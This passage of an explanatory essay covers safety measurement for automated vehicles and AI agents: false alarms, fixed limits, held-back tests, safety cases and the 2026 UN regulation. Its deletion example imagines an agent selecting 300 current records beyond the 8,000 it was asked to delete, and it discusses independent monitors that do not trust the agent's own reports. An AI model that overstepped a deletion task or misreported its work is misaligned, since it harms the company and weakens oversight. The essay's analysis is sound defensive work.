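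Even a long list of measures covers only the harms that somebody thought of, and each added measure raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a developer tracks 20 independent measures, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking worse by luck after a harmless update. The chance that at least one looks worse is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. To bring this down to 5 percent, the developer would have to limit each measure's chance of a false alarm to 0.26 percent, which would make real deterioration harder to detect.

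### Limits that nothing can offset

A fixed limit stops good results on some factors from making up for a dangerous result on another, as long as the developer applies it to each event before averaging. An RSS safe distance can serve as such a limit.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, contains several fixed limits. As published, it forbids a system to weigh lives by personal characteristics or to prioritize people inside the vehicle over those outside. After a crash, the vehicle must aim to stop, and it may not resume normal driving until it has been confirmed to be in a safe state.

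The rule on crashes addresses what went wrong when the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. However, it accepts confirmation from the system's self-checks, and Cruise's software had the pedestrian's location wrong. A self-check that relied on the same location could have let the car drive on.

Limits also need exceptions. The same regulation caps horizontal acceleration at 2.4 m/s² for vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, but allows more in an emergency. Without that exception, a rule meant to prevent falls would stop a shuttle from braking hard to avoid hitting a child. Every exception requires a judgment about when it applies, so limits reduce the room for trade-offs but don't eliminate it.

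### The tail and the worst events

Reporting the worst cases separately can reveal disasters that an average hides. The two imaginary driving programs both averaged 0.94, but one killed someone in its hundredth scene. If the developer also reports the mean of the worst 1 percent of scenes, that program scores 0 and the other still scores 0.94. This mean uses only a hundredth of the data, so its margin of error is about ten times as wide as the overall average's if scores vary as much among the worst scenes as elsewhere.

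The most severe events are too few for statistical analysis, so investigators need to examine them one by one. The Commission's 2022 regulation requires the vehicle to record every detected collision, emergency manoeuvre and system failure, along with the software version in use. An investigator can then trace an event to a specific release instead of seeing it only in data pooled across the fleet.

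None of this reveals a fault that has not yet caused harm. To find out whether one faulty update could affect a whole fleet, engineers have to identify the software, maps and remote operators that all the cars share.

### Outside and held-back measurement

Outside sensors can keep a system's own mistakes out of its score. A roadside laser scanner in Tempe would have recorded the pedestrian's true path regardless of how Uber's software classified her. Salah and colleagues describe units that cover a radius of up to 100 metres and record people as anonymous points, which protects privacy better than video. But the units' range shrinks in heavy rain, fog and snow, and a city can afford them at only some junctions.

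The equivalent for AI agents is a monitor that the agent does not control. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out ten principles for managing agents. An agent accumulates memory and meets new inputs, so it may stop behaving as it did when its developer approved it. The principle of runtime assurance therefore requires continuous monitoring that runs independently of the agent and does not rely on the agent's own reports. Some developers run auxiliary agents in parallel to do this monitoring. These use more computing power, and an auxiliary agent built on the same model as the agent it monitors may make the same mistakes.

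A regulator can also withhold a measure from developers so that nobody optimizes for it. If a developer trains its software to keep TTC long, for example, the regulator could count how often other drivers brake hard near its cars. Gaming TTC would not lower that count unless the cars also disturbed other drivers less.

The drawback is that the developer can't use the measure to improve its product, and each result it learns makes the measure less independent. If an unsafe release has a 10 percent chance of passing a held-back test by luck, a developer that submits 20 such releases has an 88 percent chance that at least one passes. The regulator therefore has to limit the number of attempts or keep changing the test. The 2022 regulation lets approval authorities check any of its technical requirements with their own tests, so they could use situations the developer has not practised.

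### Safety cases and the UN regulation

The Commission's regulation suggests a target of one death per ten million hours of operation. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system meets this target would take 30 million hours without a death by Kalra and Paddock's method, or 34 years for 100 cars driving day and night. A manufacturer that wants approval sooner has to rely on other evidence.

A safety case organises that argument. It starts with a claim, such as "the car does not pass a school bus whose stop arm is out". The developer divides this into smaller claims, such as that the car recognises the bus, that it stays stopped and that remote assistants advise it correctly, then attaches evidence to each. Dividing the claim can reveal a gap that a driving score would not. In Austin, for example, a Waymo car stopped correctly and drove on only after a remote assistant gave it the wrong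 answer.

Koopman was the principal author of UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020. The standard is built around safety cases and sets no pass mark for safety. It calls for developers to monitor safety performance indicators, each of which ties a measure and a threshold to a claim. If the claim is that a software update has stopped the school-bus violations, new violations disprove it even if nobody is hurt.

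The first UN regulation for automated driving systems takes a similar approach. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft emphasises the safety case rather than prescribing a single performance metric. Manufacturers must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They also need an audited safety management system, credible test tools, an onboard data recorder and continuous monitoring after approval, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

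The regulation is not yet in force. More than half of the 62 parties to the underlying 1958 agreement voted on it in June 2026 and backed it unanimously, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object. Unless 13 of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. The United States, China and Canada voted for a parallel text under a 1998 agreement. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes that text as a non-binding template that each country may choose to adopt.

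This is strong evidence that regulators have moved away from single scores, but it is too early to know whether the approach prevents harm. Some details are also unsettled. A British paper from September lists requirements in the regulation that have no matching assessment, and assessments that have no matching requirement. Under a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they define a competent and careful driver, and no approach would count as better than another. That flexibility could matter a great deal, because the skilled-driver models that De Gelder and Op den Camp compared had very different collision counts.

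### An unprotected left turn

Suppose an automated car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. It needs 3 seconds to clear the oncoming lane. An oncoming car is 60 metres from the crossing point and travelling at 15 m/s, so it will arrive in 4 seconds. If the automated car turns now, it will clear the lane one second before the other car arrives.

If the automated car goes, the oncoming driver may be startled and brake. A driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 3 m/s² stops 7.5 metres short of the crossing point. In a third version, a lorry hides the oncoming car completely.

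| | TTC when the software decides | Predicted gap | PET afterwards | Oncoming driver's braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming driver keeps going | Infinite | 1 s | 1 s | None |
| Oncoming driver brakes and stops | Infinite | 1 s | Over 3 s | 3 m/s² |
| Lorry hides the oncoming car | Infinite | None calculated | 1 s or more, if nobody speeds up | Depends on when the driver reacts |

TTC is infinite in every row because the automated car is still stationary. PET makes the encounter with the startled driver look the safest. A developer therefore needs the predicted gap for the decision whether to turn, and the oncoming driver's braking to judge the turn afterwards.

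Two fixed limits would prevent all three turns. If the car may start only with a predicted gap of at least 2 seconds, the next car must be at least 5 seconds away. To be sure of that, the turning car has to see 75 metres of empty lane if oncoming traffic is moving at 15 m/s, or 100 metres at 20 m/s. If the lorry leaves only 50 metres visible, the car must wait or edge forward for a better view.

These limits cost time. If oncoming cars arrive at random at a rate of q per second, the average wait for a gap of T seconds is

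(e^(qT) − 1) / q − T

With 1,200 oncoming cars an hour, the average wait is 4.4 seconds for a 1-second margin (T = 4) and 7.9 seconds for a 2-second margin. A 4-second margin raises the wait to 21 seconds, and impatient drivers behind may start to overtake. So the developer still trades safety against delay when setting the limit, but does so once, in advance, and can't offset a dangerous turn with quick ones.

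A roadside scanner with a range of 100 metres could measure the oncoming car's braking for 6.7 seconds before it reached the junction. If the developer tunes its software on predicted gaps, a regulator could withhold the braking data from the developer and use it as a check. The developer's report would give the average gap and list every turn that forced another driver to brake hard. In the safety case, these turns would count against the claim that the car does not make others take emergency action.

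### An agent asked to delete old records

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete customer records more than seven years old, and 8,000 of its records qualify. The agent selects 8,300, because 300 current customers have no date and it treats a missing date as very old. About 96 percent of the selected records are correct, which would look good as an average. A weighted score such as AURA's γ could also lead to automatic approval of the deletion if irreversibility had little weight, though AURA's concentration measure might flag it.

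The company can instead put limits in the database software, where the agent can't change them. The software blocks the deletion of any record that has no date or that the company must keep for a lawsuit. It also keeps every deletion reversible until the company has successfully restored a backup in a test.

Checking every record matters when few are dangerous. A reviewer who looks at 50 of the 8,300 records at random has a 16 percent chance of missing all 300 blank dates. If five records are needed for a lawsuit, a reviewer who looks at 100 has only a 6 percent chance of finding one. The software can compare all 8,300 with the legal list in seconds, but the comparison is reliable only if the list is complete.

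The database can independently run the company's own query and count 8,000 qualifying records. This doesn't match the agent's 8,300, so the job stops, whatever the agent reports about its work. The person asked for approval should then see the 300 extra records, because a request that only says to approve 8,300 deletions would be easy to approve without checking. Casper and Mindermann cite research warning that attackers can exploit this kind of approval fatigue.

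The company can also keep the deletion reversible for 30 days by moving records to a holding area in batches of 500 before erasing them. Casper and Mindermann describe similar designs, which group an agent's actions into chunks that people can undo together. They also recommend a range of interventions, from slowing or pausing an agent to shutting it down, so the company doesn't have to end the whole job over one suspicious batch.

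The drawback of reversibility here is that the company keeps personal data for another month. If the law requires erasure by a certain date, the company has to start earlier or shorten the holding period. Refusing to delete anything would therefore not be a safe default.

Casper and Mindermann suggest relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This saves reviewers' time, but a clean record can be weak evidence of reliability. After 500 deletions without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent, and 500 correctly sorted emails would provide almost no evidence about deletions. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that the evidence is considerably less mature for some of their principles than for others.

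### Decisions, selective reporting and paperwork

A fair objection is that someone or something must still decide yes or no. A brake controller has to brake or not, and an approval gate has to let a deletion through or hold it. Any rule that turns several measures into one decision is itself a composite. For example, "stop if any limit is crossed" is the worst-mark rule, with the value judgments made when the thresholds are set.

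That rule can also be dangerous in a car. If five independent checks each cause one false emergency stop per 10,000 miles, the car makes one every 2,000 miles, and traffic may hit it from behind. To get back to one per 10,000, the developer must loosen each check until it gives a false alarm only once in 50,000 miles, and the checks will then miss more real dangers. For split-second control, one well-chosen number may be better. The log can still keep all the inputs, so that an investigator can see more than the number the controller used. An approval gate can tolerate more false alarms, since it can usually delay an action or ask for evidence.

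A second danger is selective reporting. When a developer tracks 20 measures, at least one will often improve by chance even if the software has not, and the developer can publicize that one. A long list also doesn't make up for weak measures, as horn use in Tesla's European submission shows. The best protection is to fix the measures, thresholds and exclusions before collecting the data, then publish every result. A proposal for the UN guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* refers manufacturers to several published collections of metrics. This gives manufacturers better options, but they would still choose which measures to use.

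Safety cases can also fail when people treat them as paperwork. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards. Its preparers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they had treated the work as a formality. Having a safety case also did not prevent Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses.

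These failures are good reasons to distrust a safety case that only its author has read. UL 4600's indicators help because events on the road can prove a claim false. The indicators work only if someone outside the project checks the claims and has the power to stop deployment when one proves false.

### Where a single number works well

A single number works well for emergency braking, because the system has one urgent decision to make and a clear physical quantity to base it on. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash support this, at least with ideal sensors. Minimum TTC also works well for comparing two software versions in the same staged cut-in.

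A score can also set the order in which people review cases, as STARS does for agents' actions, if reviewers also check some low-ranked cases at random. A single number suits insurance pricing too, because errors for individual drivers partly cancel out across many customers. For a fleet with enough miles, a crash rate is a good way to track one defined harm, such as injury crashes on city streets, from year to year.
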